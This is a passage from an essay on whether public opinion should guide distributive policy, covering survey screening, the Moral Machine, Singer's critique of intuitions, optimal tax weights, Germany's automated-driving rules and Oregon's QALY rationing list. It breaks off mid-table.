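In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) turn reflective equilibrium into a three-step procedure for governments, starting with data on what the public thinks.

Researchers first screen the data. Rawls's competent judges were impartial and well informed and tried to overcome their prejudices, which few people do when they fill in a questionnaire. Researchers therefore discard answers that depend on mood, question order or irrelevant changes in wording. They check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and resemble the population. Where they can, they also compare what people say with what they do.

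The second step is to compare the remaining judgements with the main moral theories to see whether plausible reasons support them. A judgement has a stronger claim to shape policy if several theories support it, and no claim, however popular it is, if most reasonable theories reject it.

The third step is deliberation. If there is time and money, citizens' juries discuss the question first. A smaller group that includes policymakers, ethicists, lawyers and scientists then decides. Its members are supposed to look for a fit between the public's judgements and the theories, and to set aside their own intuitions. They need only a policy, so they do not try to find out which theory is correct, whereas an individual using Rawls's method would.

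Savulescu and colleagues try the procedure on preferences from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a driverless car should spare. They use three theories. On the Kantian theory, it is wrong to distinguish between people or to trade off their lives. On the utilitarian theory, the right choice is whatever maximises wellbeing, and on the contractualist theory, it is whatever people would choose behind a veil of ignorance.

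| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare more people | Against | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Spare the young | Against | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Spare women | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |

The screening was not strict enough. Savulescu and colleagues consider the data close to considered judgements, partly because visitors gave the same answers whether they saw pictures or read descriptions. But both versions forced visitors to choose, and most people ignore gender when they have that option. The mistake did no harm with gender, since all three theories reject a preference for women, but it could with age, where the theories disagree and support for equal treatment depends heavily on how the question is worded.

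Counting theories raises the same difficulty as counting people. Two of the three theories favour saving the greater number, but they are not independent. Harsanyi argued from the veil of ignorance to utilitarianism, and Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that people behind a veil often choose as utilitarians would. Their better argument for saving more people is that hardly anyone accepts the alternative. In an earlier study by one of them, 107 of 109 people would save five lives rather than one, and the other two would toss a coin.

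The procedure gives the public most influence where reasonable theories disagree, as they do about the value of e. Utilitarians, prioritarians and followers of Rawls all have serious arguments, so it seems the public's e should carry a lot of weight if the estimates pass the screening. It is doubtful that they would, because they depend so heavily on the type of question. Savulescu and colleagues also admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread judgement that some theories support and others reject. A broader finding might be better evidence, such as that people in many countries accept a gap more readily when it reflects work than when it reflects luck.

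### Singer's case against intuitions

Savulescu and colleagues assume, as most moral philosophers do, that intuitions can help justify a moral view. They add that wide agreement across cultures supports the view further, unless a bias explains the agreement. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), thinks that bias often explains such agreement.

Singer's main example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people would throw a switch to divert it to a track where it will kill one person, but they would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that justifies both reactions, but Singer thinks there is nothing to justify. He cites brain scans by the psychologist Joshua Greene, which suggest that the thought of pushing someone provokes a strong emotional response and the thought of throwing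 a switch does not. For most of human evolution, people could kill each other only at close quarters, so they evolved a horror of killing that way. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing existed a million years ago.

More recent research supports part of this account. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* (2024), report that 59% of people in one study approved of hitting a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor onto the track, while 31% approved of pushing him by hand. Hardly anyone believes that the difference between using a switch and pushing by hand matters morally, but Caviola and Greene acknowledge that calling it irrelevant is itself a value judgement. Psychologists can show what causes an intuition, but they need a moral premise to conclude that the cause discredits it.

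Singer also rejects the comparison with science. A scientific theory has to explain the observations, but a moral theory has to say what people ought to do, and the best one might contradict every intuition they have. He argues that even an intuition shared by people everywhere might show only that they have a common evolutionary history. If he is right, surveys in 60 countries do not provide 60 independent pieces of evidence about what is just.

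The usual reply is that a theory has to start from intuitions. Singer's own best-known argument, that people in rich countries ought to give much more to famine relief, starts from one. According to *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015), it relies on the claim that a man walking past a drowning child ought to save the child even if it muddies his suit.

Singer knows this objection, and suggests separating judgements that people owe to evolution and culture from those with a rational basis. He thinks the rational ones include the judgement that five deaths are worse than one and Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one person's good is no more important than another's. He admits that it is hard even to say what a rational basis would be. His axioms are also too weak to settle disputes about inequality. A prioritarian can agree that nobody matters more than anyone else and still hold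 that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. To prove her wrong, Singer would need another premise, and it is hard to see where he could get one except from an intuition.

In *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (1993) tries to do without moral intuitions because he thinks relying on them merely confirms what people already believe. He starts from people's nonmoral goals, such as staying healthy, and asks which moral principles each person would have reason to want others to follow. These principles must be impartial, or nobody else would find them convincing. He concludes that everyone should endorse maximising the achievement of everyone's goals.

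But the rule "give priority to whoever is worst off" is also impartial, and it would probably serve a poor person's goals better than a rule that maximises the total. Baron needs a reason other than her nonmoral goals for her to prefer his rule.

So it seems any theory of distribution has to rely on some moral judgements, but it doesn't follow that every popular judgement is a good one to use. Singer's method of asking what causes a judgement, and whether that cause is relevant, is still useful for deciding which judgements to trust.

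### Framing effects in judgements of fairness

In *Biases in choices about fairness*, Michaelson (2015) looked for such causes in judgements about fair division. Psychologists have known for decades that how a gamble is presented affects whether people accept it. Michaelson suspected that the same would be true of distributions, because a 1% chance of getting nothing resembles a society in which 1% of people get nothing.

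He asked 288 people in New York parks to choose prizes to be awarded at random to 100 school-leavers. The respondents did not know them and had nothing to gain. No respondent saw both versions of a question he planned to compare.

| Choice | Chose the more equal prizes |
|---|---|
| 33 students get $2,500, or 34 get $2,400; the rest get nothing | 78% |
| The same choice, but 66 of the others get $2,400 either way | 86% |
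| The first choice again, but 66 students have already lost in an earlier round | 91% |
| 7 students get $1,000, or all 100 get $70 | 61% |
| 7 students get $10, or all 100 get 70 cents | 36% |

The first and third choices lead to the same prizes, but support for the more equal option differed by 13 percentage points. In the third, the only one of 34 students to lose the final round stands out, whereas in the first that student is hard to notice among 67 losers. Michaelson concludes that people judge inequality with the same mental shortcuts they use for risk.

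His evidence is weaker for the second choice. He reports the rise from 78% to 86% as statistically significant, but two groups of 96 people would differ by this much about one time in eight even if the change had no effect. The reversal in the last two rows is probably too large to be due to chance, but the respondents may not be making a mistake. Seventy cents is almost useless, while $10 will at least buy a notebook, so a respondent might reasonably prefer that seven students get something useful.

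Even the effect of the earlier round may not be pure bias. The students learn their results together at an assembly, and being the only loser in a final could be worse than being one of 67 losers in a single draw. A respondent who thought of this was responding to a real difference. Atkinson's formula does not account for who stands out, but many of Amiel and Cowell's students did not accept this feature, so calling the respondent's answer a bias assumes that the formula is right on a disputed point.

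At most, then, Michaelson has shown that the strength of people's preference for equality depends on presentation. In the first three choices, a large majority preferred the more equal prizes whatever the format. This dependence on presentation makes it harder to get a precise value of e from a survey, but it is less of a problem for finding out which way people lean. It also isn't a reason to ask philosophers instead, because Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that framing affects philosophers' intuitions too.

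### The transfer principle as a test

Economists build the transfer principle into their formulas, and many people reject it. Either the public is wrong or the principle is.

Amiel and Cowell asked 620 students whether a country is better off with incomes of 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13 than with 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. The principle implies that it is, and 47% of the students agreed. If everybody else counts as rejecting the principle, about 291 students were for it and 329 against. Suppose that each student was independently right 51% of the time, and that the principle seemed as likely to be true as false beforehand. The students' answers then make it more than four times as likely to be false as true. But if each was right 49% of the time, the same answers make it more than four times as likely to be true as false. The count is therefore no use without knowing whether students are good judges of such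 cases.

Confusing wellbeing with wealth would not explain these answers, so a critic could not use it to discredit them. Caviola and Greene suggest that some people who want to give priority to the worse off make this mistake. But the question here was about income, and an extra unit of income is likely to do more for the person with 4 than for the person with 7, so thinking about money should make people favour the transfer.

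Singer might say that people evolved to care about rank. To discredit the answers, he would also have to show that rank is morally irrelevant, as he does for the difference between pushing someone and throwing a switch. The students seem to object that the transfer leaves the poorest person further behind the next one up, and it isn't obvious that this is irrelevant.

Defenders of the principle also need to justify it. If economists accept it because such transfers look like improvements, they are relying on the intuitions of a small and unusual group, which have no better standing than the students'. They could instead derive it from a theory, but the theories disagree. Utilitarians and prioritarians usually favour the transfer. A follower of Rawls is indifferent, because the worst-off person has 1 either way. A libertarian's view depends on whether the person with 7 agreed to the transfer.

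The students' reason could be a good one even for a utilitarian. Suppose that wellbeing is the logarithm of income, except that the poorest person also suffers from being far behind the next. The transfer changes the incomes of the two people involved from 4 and 7 to 5 and 6, which raises the sum of their wellbeing by

ln(5 × 6) − ln(4 × 7) = ln(30/28) ≈ 0.069

The transfer also widens the gap above the poorest person from 3 to 4. If this hurts her more than losing 7% of her income would, total wellbeing falls and a utilitarian should oppose the transfer. A prioritarian should oppose it even if it hurts her somewhat less, because she is the worst off.

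This is a problem for the principle as a claim about income. In that form, *every* such transfer counts as an improvement, whatever other people have, so a single sound counterexample refutes it, however many people accept the counterexample. The students found the objection, but how many of them shared it adds little. A version of the principle about wellbeing is safer because it would already count the harm to the poorest person. How often the income version fails depends on how much it hurts to fall behind, and researchers would have to learn that by studying poor people's lives rather than students' opinions about Alfaland.

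Some students may object to the wider gap even if it hurts nobody, and they would still disagree with the theorists. But utilitarians, prioritarians, followers of Rawls and nearly all the students can agree that moving income from the richest person to the poorest is an improvement, as long as none is lost in the transfer. A government that makes only such transfers does not need to rely on the disputed principle.

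## Whether public opinion has democratic authority over distribution

A government may have to respect public opinion about inequality even if the public is a poor judge of justice. Citizens may be entitled to decide how their society distributes income, much as a patient is entitled to refuse an operation she would be wise to have. A rule they reject may also fail because they evade it, refuse to buy products that comply with it, or elect a government that repeals it.

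Whether a policy is just, whether lawmakers are entitled to reject it, and whether it would fail in practice are separate questions. Suppose an inheritance tax is just. Parliament may still be entitled to reject it, and a finance minister who imposed it by decree would wrong the voters even if it improved the distribution. The tax's survival would depend on how people behave, since they might object to it and still pay.

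### From opinions to tax rates

Economists who study income tax have worked out in some detail how opinion could become policy. In their usual theory, the best tax is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. If people would earn the same whatever the tax, and an extra dollar does more for the poor than for the rich, the best tax takes all income and shares it out equally. Francis Edgeworth drew this conclusion in 1897, but hardly anyone wants such a tax.

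The economist Matthew Weinzierl, in *The Promise of Positive Optimal Taxation* (2014), proposed starting from the principles people actually hold. Most of the people he surveyed rejected what utilitarianism implies about several features of tax policy. They preferred policies based at least partly on equal sacrifice, the old principle that paying tax should cost everyone the same amount of wellbeing. If u(z) is the wellbeing a person gets from an income of z, and T is her tax, then

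u(z) − u(z − T)

must be the same for everybody. This principle leaves the rich richer, because it shares out the burden of taxation and does not ask whether the incomes were fair to begin with.

It is also consistent with very different taxes. If one person earns $10,000 and pays $1,000, the tax owed by someone who earns $40,000 depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful as income rises.

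| Wellbeing rises with | Tax on $40,000 | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of income | $2,026 | 5% |
| The logarithm of income | $4,000 | 10% |
| Minus one divided by income | $12,308 | 31% |

So majority support for equal sacrifice is not majority support for any particular tax, or even for taking a larger share from the rich. Weinzierl gave weights to both the principle and the utilitarian goal, then used American data to calculate the best taxes for the combination. These taxes resembled actual American policy, with a good deal of redistribution but little use of traits such as height that predict earnings. The resemblance suggests that he has correctly described what shapes American taxes, but it doesn't show that those taxes are right.

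Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, evaluate small reforms without specifying an overall goal. They give each person a weight, the value society places on an extra dollar for her, and count a small reform as an improvement if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. The weights can depend on almost anything people consider relevant, such as family background, tax already paid, or whether a person on benefits would work if there were no benefits.

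To estimate some of these weights, they asked about 1,100 Americans in December 2012 which of two invented families more deserved a $1,000 tax break. Respondents favoured families with less money left after tax, but also those that had paid more tax. Most thought that a family earning $50,000 and paying $15,000 in tax was more deserving than one earning $40,000 and paying $5,000, although both had $35,000 left and a utilitarian would normally consider them equally deserving.

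To get from these answers to a tax rate, suppose that a family's claim to a tax break depends on

c − b × T

where c is what it has left, T is the tax it has paid, and a lower result means a stronger claim. The number b says how many extra dollars of spending money one extra dollar of tax offsets. If nobody changes how much she earns, the best tax makes all claims equal, because otherwise moving a dollar towards a stronger claim would be an improvement. Now compare two families, one earning a dollar more than the other. If it pays t of that dollar in tax, it keeps 1 − t, and the claims are equal when 1 − t = b × t. The tax on each extra dollar is therefore

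t = 1 / (1 + b)

Saez and Stantcheva estimate that b is between 0.37 and 0.65, depending on which hypothetical families they include, which gives tax rates of 61% to 74%. The rate is 85% for self-described liberals and 57% for self-described conservatives. If one family earns $50,000 and another earns $100,000, the richer family would end up with $7,500 more than the poorer one at the liberals' rate and $21,500 more at the conservatives' rate.

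These rates are too high for practical use because people earn or report less income when taxes rise. Saez and Stantcheva allow for this in another calculation and get a rate of 57% for the highest earners, even if an extra dollar for them counts for nothing. If it counts for a third as much as an extra dollar for the average person, the rate is 47%.

Allowing for changes in work also causes a deeper problem. Suppose the weights rise with the tax a person pays. Ann and Ben are equally well off, but Ann pays a large fixed charge and works long hours, while Ben pays a high rate on extra earnings, works less and pays less tax in total. A dollar then counts for more if Ann gets it, so moving $100 from Ben to Ann is an improvement. Suppose the government then swaps their tax rules, adjusting the amounts so that each stays exactly as well off. Nobody gains or loses, so the swap is neutral under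 these weights. But Ben now pays more tax, so moving the $100 back is also an improvement. Swapping the rules again returns both to where they started, even though, under these weights, two of the steps were improvements and none was a loss.

Sher (2021) proves in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* that such circles arise whenever the weights depart from an essentially utilitarian structure, as they were designed to do. A respondent with consistent but non-utilitarian views about taxes must therefore disagree with some of the comparisons her own estimated weights imply. The rates of 61% to 74% avoid the circle only because they were calculated on the assumption that taxes don't affect what people earn, which everybody knows is false. A government can hardly claim democratic authority for carrying out people's wishes if it uses a method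 that misrepresents them.

### No planner to speak for society

Saez and Stantcheva take society's preferences as given and leave aside how politics might produce them. They call estimating weights from surveys a step towards a positive theory, one that describes rather than prescribes, and they do not claim that their respondents have a right to set taxes. But they call the resulting taxes "optimal", which a reader could easily take as advice.

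Schokkaert and Tarroux, who cite Weinzierl's proposal, think it is premature to use such results directly to decide what taxes ought to be. Most questions in representative surveys are simplistic, the experiments are highly stylised, and people change their views when they learn more. These are good reasons to wait, but "premature" suggests that better surveys would eventually be enough, and no survey can show that its results should bind anyone.

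Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, objects that when Saez and Stantcheva write of "society's concerns for fairness", they seem to assume an outside authority, perhaps a moral philosopher, who assigns weights to everyone else. He points out that a democracy has no planner outside it. The United States Constitution gives Congress the power to tax for the "general Welfare" without defining the term, and Americans disagree about what their country should try to achieve.

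Manski would still like economists to write down social welfare functions, provided that these reflect what citizens want for other people as well as for themselves. In one of his examples, a planner can offer an extra option, which could be a new treatment, to a limited share of the population. Let f be the share who are offered it, G the average benefit of having the option, and B the average strength of people's dislike of unequal access. In a simple version, the offer changes total satisfaction by

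G × f − B × f × (1 − f)

The second part is zero if everyone or no one has access, and largest if half do. Suppose G is 1, B is 2, and there is enough of the treatment for 40% of people. Offering it to all 40% changes the total by 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08, and offering it to fewer people also lowers the total, so the planner gives it to nobody. If there were enough for 60%, offering it to all 60% would change the total by 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12, so the planner would do that.

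A vote could easily go against the planner's decision. B would also be 2 if one person in ten minded unequal access with a strength of 20 and the other nine did not mind at all. The planner would then withhold the treatment from everyone because a tenth of the population objected, while a majority would presumably vote to offer it. So adding up citizens' preferences is not the same as letting citizens decide, even when the preferences are entirely their own.

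Manski accepts that choosing how to combine preferences is a moral decision, and that nobody yet knows what the population's preferences are. He suggests that, for now, economists work out the best policy under several assumptions about those preferences. They can then help a legislature by showing which tax follows from each view, but the legislature has to choose among the views.

### A survey is not a vote

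In some respects a good survey reflects citizens' opinions better than an election does. About a third of eligible Americans do not vote even in presidential elections, and the poor are less likely to vote than the rich. A pollster can correct for this and can also ask about inequality alone, whereas a voter has to take a party's tax policy together with everything else it proposes.

An election binds people, including those who stayed at home, largely because every citizen had the right to take part under rules that were fixed before anyone knew the answers. A perfect forecast published the day before would bind nobody, although it would contain the same information as the result. If democratic authority came from reflecting opinion accurately, officials should often follow surveys rather than election results. But in a survey, researchers choose who takes part and what to ask, and they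 may even choose between the median and the mean after seeing the data. Everyone else has no say, and most people never learn that the survey took place.

Respondents also may not know what they are deciding. The people who judged Saez and Stantcheva's invented families were choosing who deserved $1,000, and could not have known that their answers would be used to calculate a tax rate of around 70%. Voters are often badly informed too, as the widespread mistakes about who pays the estate tax show. But opponents of a tax have a strong reason to tell voters during a campaign what it would cost them, whereas a survey respondent usually has only the researcher's description and a few minutes to consider it.

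Members of a citizens' jury can form better-considered views because they hear evidence and argue for days, but this does not by itself give them authority over everyone else. Ireland handled this sensibly when it reconsidered its ban on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens discussed the question and made recommendations, but the whole electorate decided in a referendum in 2018.

Voters can also remove a government whose taxes they dislike, but they have no comparable way to remove a value of e. If the UK Treasury adopted 0.48 for life satisfaction, officials might use it in thousands of appraisals that few voters would hear about, and nothing would require a new survey when opinions changed. A legislature could fix much of this by debating the number, adopting it for five years and then requiring a new survey. The number would then have democratic authority, but that authority would come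 from the legislature's decision, with the survey as one of the reasons for it.

A survey is probably sometimes closer to what the people want than a legislature's decisions are, because donors and lobbyists can sway legislatures. If surveys show that a large majority has wanted something for years and no government has acted, that is a reason to ask whether elections are working properly, and campaigners have good reason to quote the surveys. But an official still isn't entitled to put the surveys into effect herself, because her opponents should have a chance to dispute her view that the legislature is corrupt.

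Votes and surveys leave out some of the people who have to live with the result, including those not yet born. Manski gives the example of climate policy, where economists choose a discount rate that determines how much future losses count today. In 2007 Nicholas Stern used a low rate and recommended rapid cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used a higher one and recommended slower action. Economists usually choose the rate without asking living citizens, who could answer questions about it. Even if citizens were asked, it is not obvious that a majority of the living has the right to decide how much to leave to people who come later.

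### Wanting an outcome and authorising a means

Even a vote for less inequality would not authorise every way of reducing it. Cafe Hayek's *Preferences and Policy*, a 2011 blog post, makes this point against the journalist Chrystia Freeland, who had cited Norton and Ariely's finding that Americans prefer a more equal distribution of wealth. The post argues that a person can want a more equal country and still oppose government redistribution of income. Preferring an outcome is not a sufficient reason to give the government power to pursue it.

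The objection works against Freeland's inference. Norton and Ariely's respondents chose between pie charts and did not say who should move the wealth or how. A respondent who wants the richest fifth to own less might favour higher wages, cheaper housing or a wealth tax, and might think some of these unjust regardless of their results.

But the objection doesn't show that Americans oppose government action. In YouGov's January 2026 poll, 59% favoured federal action on the wealth gap, though they did not choose a policy. Some may have been thinking of a tax on billionaires and others of better schools, and any particular proposal might get less than half the vote.

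Researchers can narrow the gap by asking people about the means. Saez and Stantcheva's questionnaire included sliders on which people set average tax rates for four income groups, from the bottom half to the top 1%. But their estimate of 61% to 74% comes from a separate question about tax breaks. Someone could accept the comparison in that question and still reject the means, believing that a poor family is more deserving of $1,000 than a rich one but that nobody should lose two-thirds of an extra dollar to tax.

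The argument also applies to existing inequality. Current tax and property rules distribute income too, and most citizens never chose them in a survey or a referendum. If a preference for more equality cannot by itself justify a new tax, a preference for less equality cannot by itself justify keeping the existing one.

### When people reject a rule

A more modest claim is that an unpopular rule will fail. Schokkaert and Tarroux note that most people seem to care about the shape of a tax regardless of the final incomes it produces, so a policymaker who looks only at final incomes will find it hard to get her proposals adopted. Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on how a driverless car should handle an unavoidable crash, their work would be useless if citizens disliked the answer and refused to use the cars.

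This is a reason to find out what people will put up with, which can differ from what they prefer. A person may prefer that cars spare children and still buy one that ignores age, because it is cheap and rarely crashes. Most people have never asked what rules their bank or hospital follows. To predict whether a rule will fail, researchers need to know how strongly people object, whether they would notice the rule and what else they could do, and clicks on a website measure none of these very well.

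What people will accept also changes. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a model by the economists Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos in which a low-tax society and a high-tax society can each sustain themselves. Where taxes are low, income depends more on effort, so people think the rich have earned their money and support low taxes. Where taxes are high, effort makes less difference, so people attribute more of the remaining income differences to luck and support high taxes. If this is right, a survey taken before a reform may be a poor guide to opinion ten years after it. Most Stockholm residents opposed a charge for driving into the city before it was tried in 2006, but a narrow majority voted to keep it after the trial.

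Public acceptance can thus limit what a government is able to do this year without determining what it should aim for. If voters would reject equal pensions for an unpopular minority, a minister who wants equal pensions may have to wait, compromise, or try to persuade them, but their opposition gives her no reason to conclude that the minority deserves less.

### Limits on majorities

Some decisions are off limits even to a majority that votes, deliberates and can change its mind. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law, passed by an elected parliament, that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the law treated the innocent people on board as mere objects. In 1992 the US federal government rejected an Oregon plan that ranked medical treatments partly by public opinion, as unfair to disabled people.

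The usual justification for limits on majority rule extends Goodin's point about filtering preferences to votes. If everyone gets a vote because everyone counts equally, a majority cannot use its votes to make some people count for less. But people disagree about where the limits lie. A libertarian would say that no majority may take two-thirds of a person's earnings, because they are hers, while an egalitarian might say that no majority may leave a child in poverty. Using a survey or a vote to settle that dispute would assume that it is for majorities to decide.

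Germany set a limit of this sort for driverless cars. The transport minister appointed a commission, which reported in June 2017 (*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*). According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio led the commission, which included legal scholars, scientists, and representatives of industry and the churches. According to iMOVE Australia's summary of the report, one rule forbids cars in an unavoidable accident from distinguishing between people by personal features, namely age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.

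The ban on using age goes against one of the strongest preferences of the Moral Machine's users, who usually spared the young. The results came out more than a year after the commission's rules, so the commission was not overruling those users. On other points the rules and the users' preferences agree or could agree. Awad and colleagues note that the rules put human life before animal life, as most users did, and leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

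The commission was also unelected, so its rules at first had no more democratic authority than the website's results. They gained that authority through the federal government and parliament, which German voters can hold responsible. The government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, and in 2021 parliament added a ban on weighing people by personal features to the road traffic act. A car company that programmed its cars to follow the choices of a website's self-selected visitors would have no comparable democratic authority.

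It is harder to say whether majorities should also be barred from using age. A rule that spares women makes every man count for less throughout his life, whereas a rule that spares the young disadvantages each person in old age after protecting her in youth. Someone could therefore support sparing the young without thinking that the old matter less, which would make it a question for voters. But an old woman who steps into the road today never benefited from a rule that did not exist in her youth, and she has as much to fear from being killed as anyone else. The case for an absolute ban is therefore weaker for age than for gender, although a parliament could still reasonably adopt one.

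Awad and colleagues say that officials who refuse children a special status will have to explain why and deal with "the strong backlash that will inevitably occur" when a driverless car sacrifices a child. They do not say that officials must give way to public opinion. "Inevitably" is too strong, because the prediction rests on a forced choice, and many people want cars to ignore age when given that option. The public might be just as angry at a car that killed a grandmother because a computer had estimated her age.

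The demand for an explanation is sound, however strong the backlash turns out to be. Officials who overrule a widespread view owe reasons to the people who hold it, because those people will live under the rule and can vote to change it. A German minister could say that the state may not rank its citizens' lives, or that a car that guesses people's ages will sometimes be wrong. Parents who disagree can then respond, and vote against her if they find her reasons poor.

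## Public preferences in health-care rationing

Between 1989 and 1992, officials in the US state of Oregon asked the public to rate states of health, then used the ratings in a formula for rationing medical care. They abandoned the formula because they could not accept how it ranked treatments. The federal government rejected the replacement plan.

### Oregon's list

The plan grew out of a 1987 decision by Oregon's legislature to stop paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the health insurance that federal and state governments provide for poor people. The legislature intended to spend the money on care for about 1,200 pregnant women and 1,800 children. A seven-year-old boy with leukaemia died while his family was trying to raise $100,000 for a transplant. In 1989 the legislature decided to insure everyone below the federal poverty line. To afford this, it would rank all treatments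 and pay for as many as the budget allowed, starting from the top.

Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces the main documents, including an evaluation by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. A commission of eleven people, five of them doctors, drew up the list. Clinicians estimated what would happen to patients with and without each treatment. Interviewers telephoned 1,001 Oregonians and asked them to rate 29 limitations and symptoms, from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 ("good health"). The commission then calculated

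cost / (B × years)

for each treatment. B is the average improvement in a patient's quality of life, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1, and "years" is how long the improvement lasts. The result is the price of one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year in perfect health, or a longer time in worse health that counts for the same. Treatments with a lower price went higher on the list.

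For surgery on a chronic ear infection, the inputs were as follows.

| State after five years | Value | Without surgery | With surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Limited recreation and trouble learning | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Average value | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

Members of the public subtracted 0.367 from a score of 1 for perfect health for trouble learning and 0.062 for limited recreation, which leaves 0.571. By these ratings, surgery improved the average patient's quality of life by 0.241. It cost $1,500 and the benefit lasted 69 years, so one QALY cost 1,500 / (0.241 × 69), or about $90.

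Some inputs are hard to believe. One was that 15% of people with an untreated ear infection die within five years, which seems unlikely. Respondents also deducted more for headaches or dizziness (0.305) than for blackouts, seizures or coma (0.114). The low figure for blackouts probably comes from the design of the interview. According to *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the congressional evaluation, interviewers mentioned blackouts only as part of a worst-case state, in which the person was also stuck in bed and needed help to eat. In an earlier survey in San Diego, the deduction for loss of consciousness was 0.407.

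### Tooth caps and ectopic pregnancies

The commission released a preliminary list in May 1990. According to Baron and Ubel's *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (2001), it ranked surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can be fatal, about as high as capping a tooth.

The physician David Hadorn explained the arithmetic in 1991. Capping a tooth cost about $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy cost $4,015 and improved it by 0.71 for 48 years. In both cases a QALY cost just under $120. For the price of one operation the state could cap a tooth for about 105 people, and by the formula they would together gain as much as a woman who would otherwise have died.

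Hadorn thought that the formula left out the duty people feel to rescue someone who is about to die. In his view, people do not think that any number of small benefits to others can outweigh this duty. If he is right, better data would not have fixed the list. Other researchers blame the ratings. Baron and Ubel describe a person who rates a condition halfway between death and normal health, but who would rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people of it. Her rating implies that a cure is worth half a life, but her choice implies that it is worth less than a quarter. Ratings may also exaggerate minor complaints. In one study, people gave an average rating of 92 out of 100 to life with a small cyst on the hand that hurts about once a month. By that rating, removing 13 such cysts does more good than saving a life.

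Baron and Ubel suspected that the people who read the list were partly at fault, because they looked at each treatment's benefit and neglected its cost. They asked 70 people online to rate 16 treatments whose costs were shown, and then gave each person a ranking based on her own ratings. Forty-seven wanted to change their ranking, and they tended to move expensive treatments up. The average correlation between a treatment's cost and the wish to move it up was only 0.11, so this tendency can hardly explain the whole reaction in Oregon.

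The right response depends on which explanation is true. The commission was right to change the list if the ratings left out a duty to rescue, but if readers overlooked the costs, it should have defended the list and explained them. Neither the ratings nor the outcry could show which explanation was true, and the commission had no other way to tell.

It dropped cost from the formula and started again. It sorted treatments into 17 categories, such as maternity care, and ranked the categories itself after hearing from people at 47 community meetings. About two-thirds of the attendees worked in health care. Within each category, it ordered the treatments by B. It then went through the list line by line and moved whatever looked wrong. More than half of the 709 entries moved at least 25 places, and nearly a quarter moved at least 100. The state planned to pay for the first 587.

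### Why the federal government refused

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme. Health secretary Louis Sullivan refused it on August 3, 1992, under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. His department had concluded that the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's.

Respondents rated having to use a walker or wheelchair 0.373 below perfect health, which scores 1. A treatment that saves patients' lives but leaves them in a wheelchair would therefore get about 63% of the credit given to one that saves lives and restores perfect health.

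The department objected that people without a disability systematically underrate life with one. Oregon's commission had also noticed that respondents who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than other respondents did. The state's lawyers answered that the survey had only a limited effect on the final order, and the Office of Technology Assessment also found that B had surprisingly little influence on it. But Oregon's analysis showed that replacing all the survey's values with 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one by 161. Since the state's funding cutoff fell between lines 587 and 588, a move of that size could decide whether a patient got treated.

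Oregon could have corrected the bias with a better survey, for example by asking only wheelchair users, who might have rated their own lives at 0.95. But saving their lives would still have counted for less than saving other people's, and anyone who thinks everybody has an equal claim to rescue would reject the list for that reason alone. The department also made this objection when it told Oregon to stop adjusting the list for "quality of life" and "ability to function".

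Taken literally, that instruction goes too far. A hip replacement relieves pain and disability without making life much longer, so a health service that ignored quality of life could not justify paying for one. The objection seems decisive against using the ratings to compare saving one person's life with saving another's, but much weaker against using them to compare two treatments for the same patients.

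The federal government approved a revised plan in 1993, and Oregon put it into effect in 1994. The dispute continued for decades. In February 2024 Terdal, who campaigns on the issue, was urging legislators to ban the use of QALYs in the list.

### Weights for rich and poor in England

Oregon asked the public how bad each condition was, whereas economists in England have asked whose health should improve. An ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis counts a QALY the same whoever gains it, while an equity-weighted one multiplies each group's QALYs by a distributional weight that depends on e, the inequality-aversion parameter.

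In 2017 Robson, Cookson and others published an online survey of 246 people in England with a median e of 10.95. It started from the same gap as the York experiment, 74 healthy years for the richest fifth and 62 for the poorest. Someone with an e of 10.95 is indifferent between a programme that adds 7 years for the richest fifth and 3 for the poorest, and one that adds 3 and 3.5. She would give up four years for the rich to gain half a year for the poor. For small gains, the weight of the poorest fifth relative to the richest is

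(74 / 62)^10.95 ≈ 6.9

This is a precise estimate to draw from a coarse question. A respondent who is indifferent between the programmes when the second gives the poor 4 years, rather than 3.5, has an e of about 7.4 and a weight of 3.7. Cookson and colleagues gave some respondents in York feedback on what their answers implied, and the weight there was 2.6.

Suppose a new medicine costs £40 million. At £20,000 per QALY, the health service could produce 2,000 QALYs by spending that money on other care. For simplicity, suppose also that there are two groups of equal size, one whose members can expect 62 healthy years and one whose members can expect 74, and that both would lose equally from the reduction in other care.

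| QALYs | Poorer group | Richer group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
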